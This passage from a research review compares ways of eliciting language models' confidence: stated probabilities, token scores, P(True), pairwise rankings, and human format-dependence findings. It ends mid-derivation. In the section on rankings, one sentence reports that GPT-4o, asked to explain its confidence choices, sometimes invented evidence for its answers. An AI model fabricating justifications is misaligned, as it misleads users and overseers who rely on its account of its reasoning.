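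| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores have almost the same calibration error, but they tend to err in opposite directions. The score averaged 0.149 after the bare question, which was usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which was too high for every combination of model and question set. The original prompt therefore usually gave the better-calibrated score when the model's accuracy was above 50%, but never when it was below 50%.

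These opposite effects cancel in the averages but are large in the individual comparisons. The absolute difference in ECE between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and changing the text shifted the difference by 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which measure looked better calibrated. Whether a study finds stated or token confidence better calibrated could therefore depend on the text, even with the same model and the same answers.

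The token score also ranked the answers differently. Its AUROC was higher after the original prompt in all 20 combinations, a difference that a simple rescaling can't produce. Three larger Qwen2.5 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and a Ministral model with 14 billion showed the same pattern.

Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess. With the marker "Answer:" held fixed, this instruction raised the average token score from 0.185 to 0.562 and the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. A likely reason is that a chat model normally answers the bare question with a sentence such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", so it is unlikely to begin with the number, however confident it is of the year. The token score measures the probability of a particular wording, so it reflects doubt about the fact only when the prompt makes the wording predictable.

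Kim and Kang also asked the SciQ and MMLU questions with four options each. The change in the ECE comparison was then at most 0.057 for four of the models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it was 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. Clear instructions about the form of the answer, rather than the options themselves, probably explain much of the difference from free text. The simpler multiple-choice prompt already told the model to reply with only a letter, and in free text, starting from a prompt that asks only for a short guess reduces the average change from 0.287 to 0.113.

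Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. In a further test, Kim and Kang inserted an answer after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted spellings of each answer, the model's confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's main spelling than for the first alternative, although both were correct. The main spelling was also much closer to the models' own answers.

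A correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. In 46% of these pairs the two answers received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. The models still gave low confidence, 0.183 on average, to obviously unsuitable answers, such as the answer to a different question. Stated confidence therefore mostly reflects whether an answer suits the question, and much less whether it is correct.

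### One bit and a graded judgment

A written reply to a yes/no question shows only whether the model's credence is above or below a threshold. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced a graded measure, P(True). Answers with P(True) values of 0.55 and 0.98 would both produce a written "True".

The loss of information limits how well a one-bit answer can correlate with anything graded. If a model says "yes" to a share $s$ of its answers, and always to the ones it is surest of, the Spearman correlation between its replies and its confidence is about

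$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3s(1-s)}.$$

This is 0.87 when half the replies are "yes" and 0.69 when 80% are.

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) reported an early measurement that can be compared with this limit. They told four models, including Llama 2 and ChatGPT, to answer a question and then say "certain" or "uncertain". The rank correlation between that word and the token probability of the answer ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. It was 0.24 for Llama 2 on questions from Google searches. Llama 2 called 81% of those answers certain, which put the limit at about 0.68, so having only two words to choose from explains only part of the gap between 0.24 and a perfect correlation.

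When Ni and colleagues sorted the answers by token probability into ten groups and compared group averages, the correlation rose to between 0.48 and 0.95 in seven of eight cases. The two measures can therefore show the same broad trend and still differ on a particular question.

A model can reject its own answer without contradicting itself. If its best guess for the Corinth Canal is 1893, and it gives that guess a 30% chance of being right, it should answer 1893 when asked for a year and "false" when asked whether 1893 is right. In Ni and colleagues' data from the same search questions, the models called between 19% and 48% of their own answers uncertain. Between 74% and 91% of those answers were wrong, compared with 58% to 70% of all answers, so calling an answer uncertain was some evidence that it was wrong. The models were far more often certain of a wrong answer (30% to 53% of all answers)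 than uncertain of a right one (2% to 8%).

Token probability seemed to do better. With a suitable threshold, it matched correctness on 66% to 73% of answers, compared with 45% to 63% for the models' words. But the researchers fitted that threshold on graded questions from the same dataset. For Llama 2 and Mistral, calling every answer uncertain would have matched correctness about 70% of the time, two points below the fitted threshold.

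### Does a claim and its negation add up to one?

A bias towards "yes" or "no" would distort P(True) just as a preference for a letter distorts option probabilities. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with any statement "acquiescence bias". It is hard to test for because a question's wording can itself invite agreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier tests that added "don't you agree" to each question, since it isn't always clear whether a "yes" to such a question means agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) avoids the problem by pairing "Is it true that" with "Is it false that".

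The most informative test checks whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation, elicited in separate conversations, sum to 1. Li and colleagues applied this test to 160 items, each with exactly one of three labels. In 100 of them, the model had to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, reading its confidence in two ways, and Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text.

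| Confidence measure | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |

Qwen rejected both the claim and its negation in 41% of the pairs when judged by its first-token probabilities, but more often accepted both when judged by its stated probabilities. The model therefore seems biased towards "no" in one format and slightly towards "yes" in the other, so a single measurement can't establish a general bias towards either answer.

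Misreading the word "not" doesn't explain the results. Since exactly one of the three labels applies, the probabilities for "the label is X" must average 1/3, and those for "the label is not X" must average 2/3. Qwen's first-token averages were 0.24 and 0.50. When Li and colleagues replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z", which means the same and contains no negation, the second average fell to 0.43. General uncertainty doesn't explain the results either, because the sums were almost as far from 1 on pairs where the model was very sure about the label.

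The items also had a multiple-choice version, so Li and colleagues could compare the two formats directly. For the same label, Qwen's yes/no probability and its option probability differed by 0.131 on average. Some of this difference arises because option probabilities must sum to 1, but separate yes/no probabilities need not. Rescaling the three yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 reduced the difference to 0.085, about two thirds of its original size.

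Stated probabilities can fail the test by more than Qwen3.8-27B's did. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in a simulation where each model was shown its own earlier probability for a claim and those of its neighbours. When they replaced the claim with its complement, they also changed every probability $p$ in the prompt to $1-p$, so the information stayed the same. Qwen3-4B's two reported probabilities summed to 1.18 on average instead of 1.

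All three models also failed in simpler cases that described both outcomes without a negation, such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue". The discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the effect of rewording a claim without changing its meaning. Other numbers in the prompt may have influenced the results, since a small model could partly copy them.

A tester can make the two reports consistent by averaging the report for the claim with one minus the report for its complement. Reports of 0.80 and 0.38 become $(0.80 + 0.62)/2 = 0.71$ for the claim and 0.29 for its complement. But averaging can mix a good report with a bad one. Imel and Qi found that by the end of their simulation, the average was more accurate than the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

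Stronger models may have less trouble with this. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 met the requirement almost perfectly for pairs of complementary claims. But meeting it for pairs doesn't guarantee agreement in other formats. Jev's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to nearly 1, but its probabilities for an item's three labels summed to 1.14 on average when Li and colleagues asked about each label separately.

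### Whose answer is it?

P(True) and stated confidence also depend on who appears to have given the answer. In a chat prompt, special markers separate the user's text from the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares models' confidence in the same answer when it is placed in the assistant's turn and when it is placed in the user's. It tests six instruction-tuned models in three formats: P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced numbers.

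The table shows how many percentage points more confident each model was on MMLU when the answer appeared to be its own.

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

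In every format, every model was more confident in an answer presented as its own, but the increase varied so much between formats that it also changed how closely they agreed. For Qwen3 30B, moving the answer from the user's turn to the assistant's raised P(True) by 7 points and the confidence expressed by the phrase by 46. Two formats could therefore agree closely about a user's answer but differ by almost 40 points about the same answer from the assistant. GPT-5.2's confidence also rose, by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

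On MMLU, the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, so at least three of the four "own" answers to each question were ones the model had not chosen. Listing the options doesn't explain the effect, because it also appeared on a version of MMLU without them, where it averaged 7.5 points for P(True), 16.5 for percentages and 19.6 for phrases.

The prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. The final question asked about "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version, and some of the increase may come from the word "your". Kim and Kang found a much smaller effect when they didn't say where an answer came from. On questions a model had got wrong, its confidence in its own wrong answer was only 0.044 higher than its confidence in another model's wrong answer.

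The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, because this reduced the average calibration error in all three formats. On MMLU, part of that improvement comes from lowering confidence that was too high overall. Only one of the four options is correct, so their confidence ratings should sum to 100%. Depending on the format, they summed to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's turn. When confidence is this high, almost anything that lowers it will improve calibration, even if it doesn't help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

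With the standard chat format, the calibration error over all four options averaged 0.22 for option probabilities, 0.29 for P(True), 0.50 for phrases and 0.61 for percentages. Option probabilities have an advantage in this comparison because they sum to 100% and so average exactly 25%. The other three formats rate each option separately, without this constraint.

### Four ways to score the same claim

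A fairer comparison gives every format the same constraint. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, did this as part of a system for answering questions with compound options, such as "a marker AND chalk" for something to write with on a whiteboard. The system first has to judge each simple answer, so for each one the researchers wrote a positive statement ("chalk fits") and a negative one ("chalk does not fit"). They then measured the model's support for the two statements in four ways:

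- In the paired choice, the model saw both statements as options A and B, and the researchers read the probabilities of the two letters.
- In the true/false format, it judged each statement in a separate prompt, and they read the probability of "True".
- In the sampling format, it answered the paired question five times, and they counted how often it chose each statement.
- In the stated format, it rated each statement separately from 0 to 10.

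If the support for the two statements is $r^+$ and $r^-$, the score of the answer is

$$s = \frac{r^+}{r^+ + r^-}.$$

This makes the scores for a statement and its negation sum to 1 in all four formats, and it reduces any general bias towards "true". If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation, the statement gets a score of 0.6.

A solver then combined the scores and picked the one compound option that could be correct. The table shows macro-F1 scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark. Macro-F1 measures accuracy averaged over answer classes, and higher is better.

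| Model | Paired choice | True/false | Sampling | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.2 | 37.6 | 47.8 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.5 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 48.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 79.8 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 78.6 |

For the models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, stated confidence was the worst guide, 19 to 26 points behind the next-worst format. Sampling did much better even though it could produce only six different scores, so a coarse scale doesn't explain the gap. These models' choices contained information, missing from their stated ratings, about which answers fitted.

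In the model with 70 billion parameters, stated confidence was less than six points behind the best format and ahead of sampling. It was also within six points of the best format on a second benchmark, of commonsense questions. Only one model of that size was tested, so the improvement could be specific to it, but it is consistent with Kumaran's finding that formats agree better in larger models.

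The results measure how useful each format was for this task, not whether the formats agreed on individual answers. Two formats could reach the same macro-F1 while getting different questions right.

The paired choice can also have the same biases as multiple choice. The positive statement was option A and the negative one option B, so a preference for A would make every answer look more likely to fit. When all four compound options use the same logical operator, this bias affects them about equally and mostly cancels. It matters more when a question mixes AND with NEITHER/NOR, because it would favor AND options, which require both answers to fit, over NEITHER/NOR options, which require both to fail. On mixed questions, adjusting Llama-3.1-8B's scores with graded examples raised its macro-F1 from 60.9 to 72.1, while on questions with a single operator the gain was at most 1.5 points.

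## Do confidence rankings agree with confidence ratings?

A model's choices can carry information that its ratings lack, as Junias and Pacheco found when small models chose between a statement and its negation. Confidence rankings apply this idea to pairs of different questions, and they separate right answers from wrong ones better than single ratings do. This doesn't show that rankings and ratings agree.

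### From choices to scores

*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) introduced the method. The model first answers every question. The tester then pairs each question with up to 15 others chosen at random. For each pair, the tester shows the model both questions with its answers and requires it to choose the one it is more confident it got right. The tester turns these choices into scores by treating each question as a player and each choice as the result of a match.

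Elo, the rating system used in chess, updates the scores after each match. If the winner has a score of $s_w$ and the loser $s_l$, the predicted chance of that result is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_l - s_w)/K}}.$$

The winner gains $K(1-P)$ points and the loser loses the same number, so surprising results move the scores more. The paper's algorithm uses this version, but an equation in its main text swaps the two scores, which would make the weaker player the favourite.

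In the default settings, every question starts at 1000 and $K$ is 400. Here is an invented example with three canals:

| Model's choice | Panama | Suez | Corinth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Panama over Suez | 1200 | 800 | 1000 |
| Suez over Corinth | 1200 | 1104 | 696 |
| Panama over Corinth | 1221 | 1104 | 675 |

Suez gained 304 points in the second match because its predicted chance of winning was only 24%. The final order matches all three choices.

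Now suppose the model chooses Corinth over Panama in the last match. The choices are circular: Panama beats Suez, Suez beats Corinth and Corinth beats Panama. Each canal has one win and one loss, so there is no reason to rank any of them first. But Elo puts Suez at 1104, Corinth at 1075 and Panama at 821, purely because of the order of the matches. The effect is large because a $K$ of 400 allows very large rating changes, and it should shrink when each question has many matches.

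The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by fitting all the choices at once. It gives each question a positive score $s$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

The tester finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely, with a penalty on extreme values so that a question that wins every match doesn't get an infinite score. The circular choices above give all three canals the same score. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo that also estimates how uncertain each score is.

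Finally, they rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. These scores can't be read as probabilities, because the lowest-ranked answer gets a 0 even if the model is almost certain of it.

### How much rankings improve discrimination

The researchers tested five leading models of 2024 on 14 multiple-choice tasks, using 250 questions from each. Their main measure was the area under the selective-classification curve (AUC). To compute it, they measured accuracy on only the most confident share of the answers, then averaged over all possible shares. Unlike AUROC, this measure also rises when the model simply gets more questions right.

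With the best scoring method for each model, confidence rankings raised the AUC by an average of 3.5 percentage points over a single rating from 0 to 1 and 1.7 points over a self-consistency method that samples 15 answers with ratings and combines them. The table shows the results for TrueSkill, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | AUC: rating | AUC: self-consistency | AUC: ranking | AUROC: rating | AUROC: self-consistency | AUROC: ranking |
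|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Rankings scored higher than single ratings for every model on both measures. Their advantage over self-consistency is less certain. On AUROC, it comes mostly from Llama, and the other four models average about 0.73 with either method. Self-consistency can also select a different answer, so its AUC partly reflects a change in accuracy.

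Some of the gain over single ratings probably comes from breaking ties. In earlier work that Shrivastava and colleagues cite, GPT-4 gave half of its answers a confidence of 0.9. Any two of those answers tie, so the ratings left at least a quarter of all answer pairs unranked.

The rankings also depend partly on how hard the questions look. When GPT-4o judged which of two questions was harder, without seeing its answers, its AUC with Elo fell from 0.872 to 0.819, still close to the 0.840 from its ratings. Asking it to explain each confidence choice didn't improve on the original AUC (0.868 compared with 0.872), partly because it sometimes invented evidence for its answers.

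### Comparing the formats on the same pair

Two formats can both separate right answers from wrong ones well and still disagree about many pairs. Across the five models, the average AUROC was 0.645 for ratings and 0.753 for rankings. Ignoring ties, this means the right answer came first in 64.5% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer under ratings, and in 75.3% under rankings. If the two formats were never wrong on the same pair, they would agree on 40% of these pairs. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, they would agree on 89%. AUROC also leaves out every pair in which both answers are right or both are wrong.

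A direct test would keep the answers fixed and count how often the model chooses the one it rated higher. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) comes close to this. The paper is mainly about training, but it also tests GPT-4.1-mini in both formats before that training. The first column below shows the AUROC of the model's ratings. The second shows how often it chose the question it went on to answer correctly, in pairs where it got exactly one right.

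| Question set | Rating | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Choices did better on four sets and worse on two, so comparing doesn't always help. On TruthfulQA, they were no better than chance. But the set-up differed from that of Shrivastava and colleagues in ways that could matter. The model chose before answering either question, whereas they showed it its answers first. The pairs also included only questions whose sampled answers differed in consistency.

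The study's introduction describes a further measure as agreement between the model's choice and its earlier confidence, but "confidence" here is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. The measure therefore compares the model's choices with the consistency of its answers rather than with its ratings. The untrained model chose the question with the more consistent answers in 55% to 68% of pairs, depending on the question set, where chance is 50%. Steyvers and colleagues have released the model's responses, so it may be possible to calculate how often its choices agree with its ratings.

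Direct comparisons exist for judgments of quality, where a model rates two texts separately and then says which is better. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), GPT-3.5's ratings and choices disagreed on 59.4% of about 42,000 pairs, and people's disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. Each judgment could favor either text or be a tie, so unrelated judgments spread evenly over the three outcomes would disagree 67% of the time. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found conflicts on 23.32% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B with a five-point scale. Both studies count tied ratings as a conflict when the choice has a winner, so their figures include cases where the rating scale was too coarse to show a preference.

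### Is the winner real?

A choice between two answers with the same rating may reveal a real difference that the rating missed, or it may be arbitrary. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports evidence of real differences. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses, and its separate scores from 0 to 100 tied on 59.8% of them. When it compared the responses directly, it declared a tie on only 3.9%, even though the prompt allowed ties. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but one response was actually better, direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

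*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the opposite problem in two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. For many pairs with almost equal scores, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. A single comparison therefore can't show whether a preference is stable.

One remedy is to let the model say that it is equally sure of both answers. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which ranks texts by how certain they sound, uses a version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. In its standard form,

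$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + \theta s_j}, \qquad \theta \ge 1,$$

and whatever probability is left after both possible wins goes to a tie. If $\theta$ is 2 and the scores are equal, each win and the tie have a probability of one third. If $\theta$ is 1, ties are impossible and the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry.

### Order effects and circular choices

The order of the two items can also decide which one wins. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models judged which of two texts was more relevant to a search. Swapping their order reversed between 24% and more than 45% of the choices, depending on the model and dataset. In about three quarters of these reversals, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders.

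Steyvers and colleagues found only a small preference for the first question, which GPT-4.1-mini chose 55% of the time, but this still means that order determines at least 10% of the choices. If the model always picks the first question in a share $b$ of pairs, always picks the second in a share $c$, and is unaffected by order in the rest, it picks the first $0.5 + (b-c)/2$ of the time. A result of 55% therefore means that $b - c$ is 0.10. Order determines a share $b + c$ of the choices, which is at least 0.10 but would be 0.50 if $b$ were 0.30 and $c$ were 0.20.

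A tester who can see token probabilities can compare two questions in both orders and add the probabilities of choosing whichever question comes first. The sum should be 1. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns against fitting Bradley-Terry to probabilities that fail this test. For example, if a model chooses Panama with probability 0.80 when Panama comes first, and Suez with probability 0.50 when Suez comes first, the sum is 1.30. Panama's probability is then 0.80 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 0.65 and removes the advantage of coming first.

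Circular choices are a separate problem, and one that ratings can't have, because numbers always have an order. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured them with a coefficient from the statistics of paired comparisons. Suppose a model compares every pair among $n$ questions, and question $i$ wins $w_i$ times. In a triple that isn't circular, exactly one question beats the other two, so the number of circular triples is

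$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

The coefficient of consistency is $1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest possible number of circular triples, which is 5 for five canals. If the choices follow a consistent order, the canals have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so $T$ is 0 and the coefficient is 1. If the last canal beats the first and nothing else changes, the wins become 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, $T$ rises to 3 and the coefficient falls to 0.4. If the second canal beats the first instead, the coefficient stays at 1 because the choices still form a consistent order.

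If a model chooses at random within each pair, a quarter of all triples are circular on average (A over B, B over C, C over A), which is close to the maximum when there are many items. Any set of ratings must disagree with a circular triple on at least one of its three pairs, so if a share $r$ of triples is circular, choices and ratings disagree on at least $r/3$ of all pairs. Even for random choices, this minimum is only about 8%, so a low rate of circular choices is very weak evidence that the formats agree.

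A model that makes few circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) may still not produce the same ranking when run again. Pokharel and colleagues had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters decide who should get housing or emergency care first. Llama made the fewest circular choices on all four datasets. Qwen made the most on three of them, yet its rankings were the most stable between runs. Shrivastava and colleagues mention occasional circular choices about confidence but don't give a rate.

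### What the order hides and reveals

A ranking doesn't show the overall level of confidence. Suppose one model's credences for Panama, Suez and Corinth are 99%, 98% and 97%, and another's are 12%, 11% and 10%. Both models should make the same choices in all three pairwise comparisons, although only the first is confident in any of the answers. Bradley-Terry scores have the same limitation, because doubling every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Allowing ties doesn't help, since a model can be equally sure of two answers at any level of confidence.

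Even if a model rates every answer at 50%, its rankings can reveal differences that the ratings hide, so ranking could be a check on uniform hedging. Real models come fairly close to this. Llama 3.1 405B's ratings had an AUROC of only 0.575, compared with 0.856 for its rankings. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on GSM8K were almost useless, but its choices were right 75% of the time.

But a correct ranking may reflect which questions are hard for any model, rather than the limits of the particular model being tested. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, collected yes/no confidence judgments from 20 frontier models on six benchmarks and tested whether differences in confidence between models matched differences in performance. Once they removed the items on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed. Mathematics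 seemed to be an exception, but there the reasoning models were trying to solve the problems before reporting their confidence. The study didn't use pairwise choices, but shared question difficulty could also account for much of the success of rankings.

### Ranking answers to one question

Before anyone ranked questions by confidence, Xiong and colleagues ranked several possible answers to the same question. Their Top-K prompt asks a model for its $K$ best guesses and the probability of each. The Pair-Rank method samples several such lists, ignores the stated probabilities and uses only the order of the guesses. It assumes that answer $u$ comes before answer $v$ with probability

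$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u) + P(v)}.$$

This method uses the Bradley-Terry formula but also requires the probabilities of all the answers to sum to 1. If a model lists 1893 before 1882 for the Corinth Canal in four of five replies, and gives no other years, the method assigns them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. The required sum makes it possible to calculate absolute probabilities from the rankings. It can't be used when ranking different questions, because any number of their answers can be right at once. The probabilities still depend on which answers the model lists, so a correct year that it never mentions gets no probability.

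With GPT-4 on six datasets, Pair-Rank, which ranks answers within a question, had an average calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.120 when confidence was measured as the share of sampled answers that agreed. Ranking therefore brought confidence closer to accuracy, but it barely changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.676 with Pair-Rank and 0.669 with agreement).

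## How much would an honest speaker's reports differ between formats?

Even an honest speaker's reports would not agree perfectly across formats. People who try to say how sure they are give different answers when only the form of the question changes. Every report also contains some noise, and labels and yes/no answers leave out distinctions that a percentage keeps. Differences between a model's reports across formats need further explanation only if they are larger than these effects would produce.

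### People and probability formats

Psychologists call it "format dependence" when the same knowledge looks well calibrated in one format and overconfident in another. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, summarise earlier work on three formats, including a 1999 study by Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson. In the half-range format, a person picks one of two answers and gives a confidence from 50% to 100%. In the full-range format, the person gives a probability from 0% to 100% that a statement is true, such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants". In interval production, the person names a range that should contain the true value with a set probability.

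Average confidence roughly matched accuracy in the half-range format, but was slightly too high in the full-range format and far too high for intervals. Ranges that people said they were 100% certain about often contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A weakness of the 1999 comparison was that its probability questions used a single cutoff (is the population above 75 million?), while its intervals had two ends. Hansson and colleagues therefore used the same intervals in both formats. Twenty students each produced 120 intervals for the populations of countries, at certainty levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another 20 students rated the probability that those intervals contained the true figure. The producers were more overconfident, by about 16 percentage points judging from the reported test statistics. When the raters then produced intervals for the same countries, they became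 about as overconfident as the producers.

The proposed explanation requires no dishonesty or bias in how people use their knowledge. Suppose someone knows the populations of three Asian countries and treats them as typical of Asia. The range from the smallest to the largest seems certain to contain Burma's population. But Burma is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth among the four countries, and in two of those positions it lies outside the range. With $n$ known countries, the chance that the range contains the true value is

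$$\frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

which is 50% for three countries and 60% for four. Someone who rates a given range can instead count how many of the countries they remember fall inside it, and that share is roughly right on average. The raters were still overconfident by about 10 points, perhaps because they remembered many of the same countries as the producers.

Later work supports the effect. Overconfidence almost disappeared in two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) when people rated intervals instead of producing them. People's 90% intervals contained the true value only 30% to 35% of the time in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*. *The samplr package*, a software tool for modelling human judgment, still uses the explanation based on small samples from memory.

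For judging language models, the small difference between the half-range and full-range formats is more relevant than the large effect for intervals, because none of the model studies compared so far asked for intervals. The half-range format resembles a two-option question followed by a percentage, and the full-range format resembles a percentage for a proposed answer. But the human results are averages and don't show how well two formats agree on single questions.

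### Words and numbers in people

Windschitl and Wells (1996), in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, ran three experiments comparing answers like "very likely" with answers like "80% chance". The verbal answers changed more when the researchers manipulated people's uncertainty, and they better predicted people's preferences and intentions. Windschitl and Wells suggested that people think in a more deliberate, rule-based way when they answer in numbers, and more intuitively when they answer in words.

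If you hold 22 raffle tickets and other people hold 56, your chance of winning is 22/78, or 28%, whether one rival holds most of the 56 or many people hold a few each. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* describes experiments of this kind from 1998, in which the distribution of the other tickets affected people's non-numeric judgments and decisions but not their numeric probabilities. Someone who gives 28% in both cases but a stronger phrase in one can be sincere in both formats, because they calculate the number but choose the phrase by how likely winning feels.

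*Investigating people's uncertainty without changing it* (Windschitl, 1996) tested whether asking for a number changes how people think, which could explain why their reports differ between formats. In five experiments, one group gave a numeric estimate before making a judgment, decision or bet, another gave a verbal estimate and a third gave none. The groups did not differ as the hypothesis predicted. The format seems to have affected the report more than the judgment behind it, although the experiments may have missed small effects.

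People also differ in how they use words. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people what probability a speaker meant by each of 14 phrases. The most common answer rose steadily from the weakest phrase to the strongest, but individual answers can vary considerably. Two honest people with the same credence may therefore choose different words, so a conversion table based on population averages will make some honest speakers look inconsistent.

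Phrases can also convey more than a probability. Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that phrases have a positive or negative direction and can help a speaker save face. "There is a chance" and "it is doubtful" could both describe a probability of 30%, but a doctor might choose between them based on what the patient needs to hear.

### Random error can look like overconfidence

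Noise affects the calibration of a speaker's reports even if the speaker's credences are calibrated. Suppose a speaker has credences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each on a third of the questions, and is right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. Each report is equally likely to match the credence, be 10 points too low or be 10 points too high.

| Report | Credences behind it | Share right |
|---|---|---|
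| 60% | 0.7 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.7 and 0.8 | 75% |
| 80% | 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.8 and 0.9 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 90% |

The speaker looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, with an expected calibration error of 0.044. The error would be zero in a format without noise. Calibration can therefore differ between two formats even when the speaker reports the same credences without bias in both.

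Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this idea to explain a conflict between two groups of studies. Researchers who sorted judgments by the true probability of the event had found them too cautious, while those who sorted questions by the reported probability had found people overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They then reproduced both effects with a model that adds random error to a true judgment. Part of the caution comes from the end of the scale, because a speaker who is certain can only err downwards from 100%.

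Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, found that a model with random error closely matched the calibration curve from almost 40,000 responses collected in their laboratory. They also found that people's tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones almost disappeared after they corrected for the ends of the scale and for accuracy entering into both of the quantities compared. Harvey (1997) objected that supporters of the random-error explanation use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

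The objection matters less for models whose average confidence is far above their accuracy. In the example, average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Gemma-3-4B was right on about 16% of a set of exam questions but reported an average confidence of about 94%. Noise can't explain that gap, because even reports drawn at random from the whole scale would average only 50%.

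### The highest correlation noise allows

Noise also limits how strongly two formats can correlate. Write the reports in formats $A$ and $B$ as

$$r_A = t_A + \varepsilon_A, \qquad r_B = t_B + \varepsilon_B,$$

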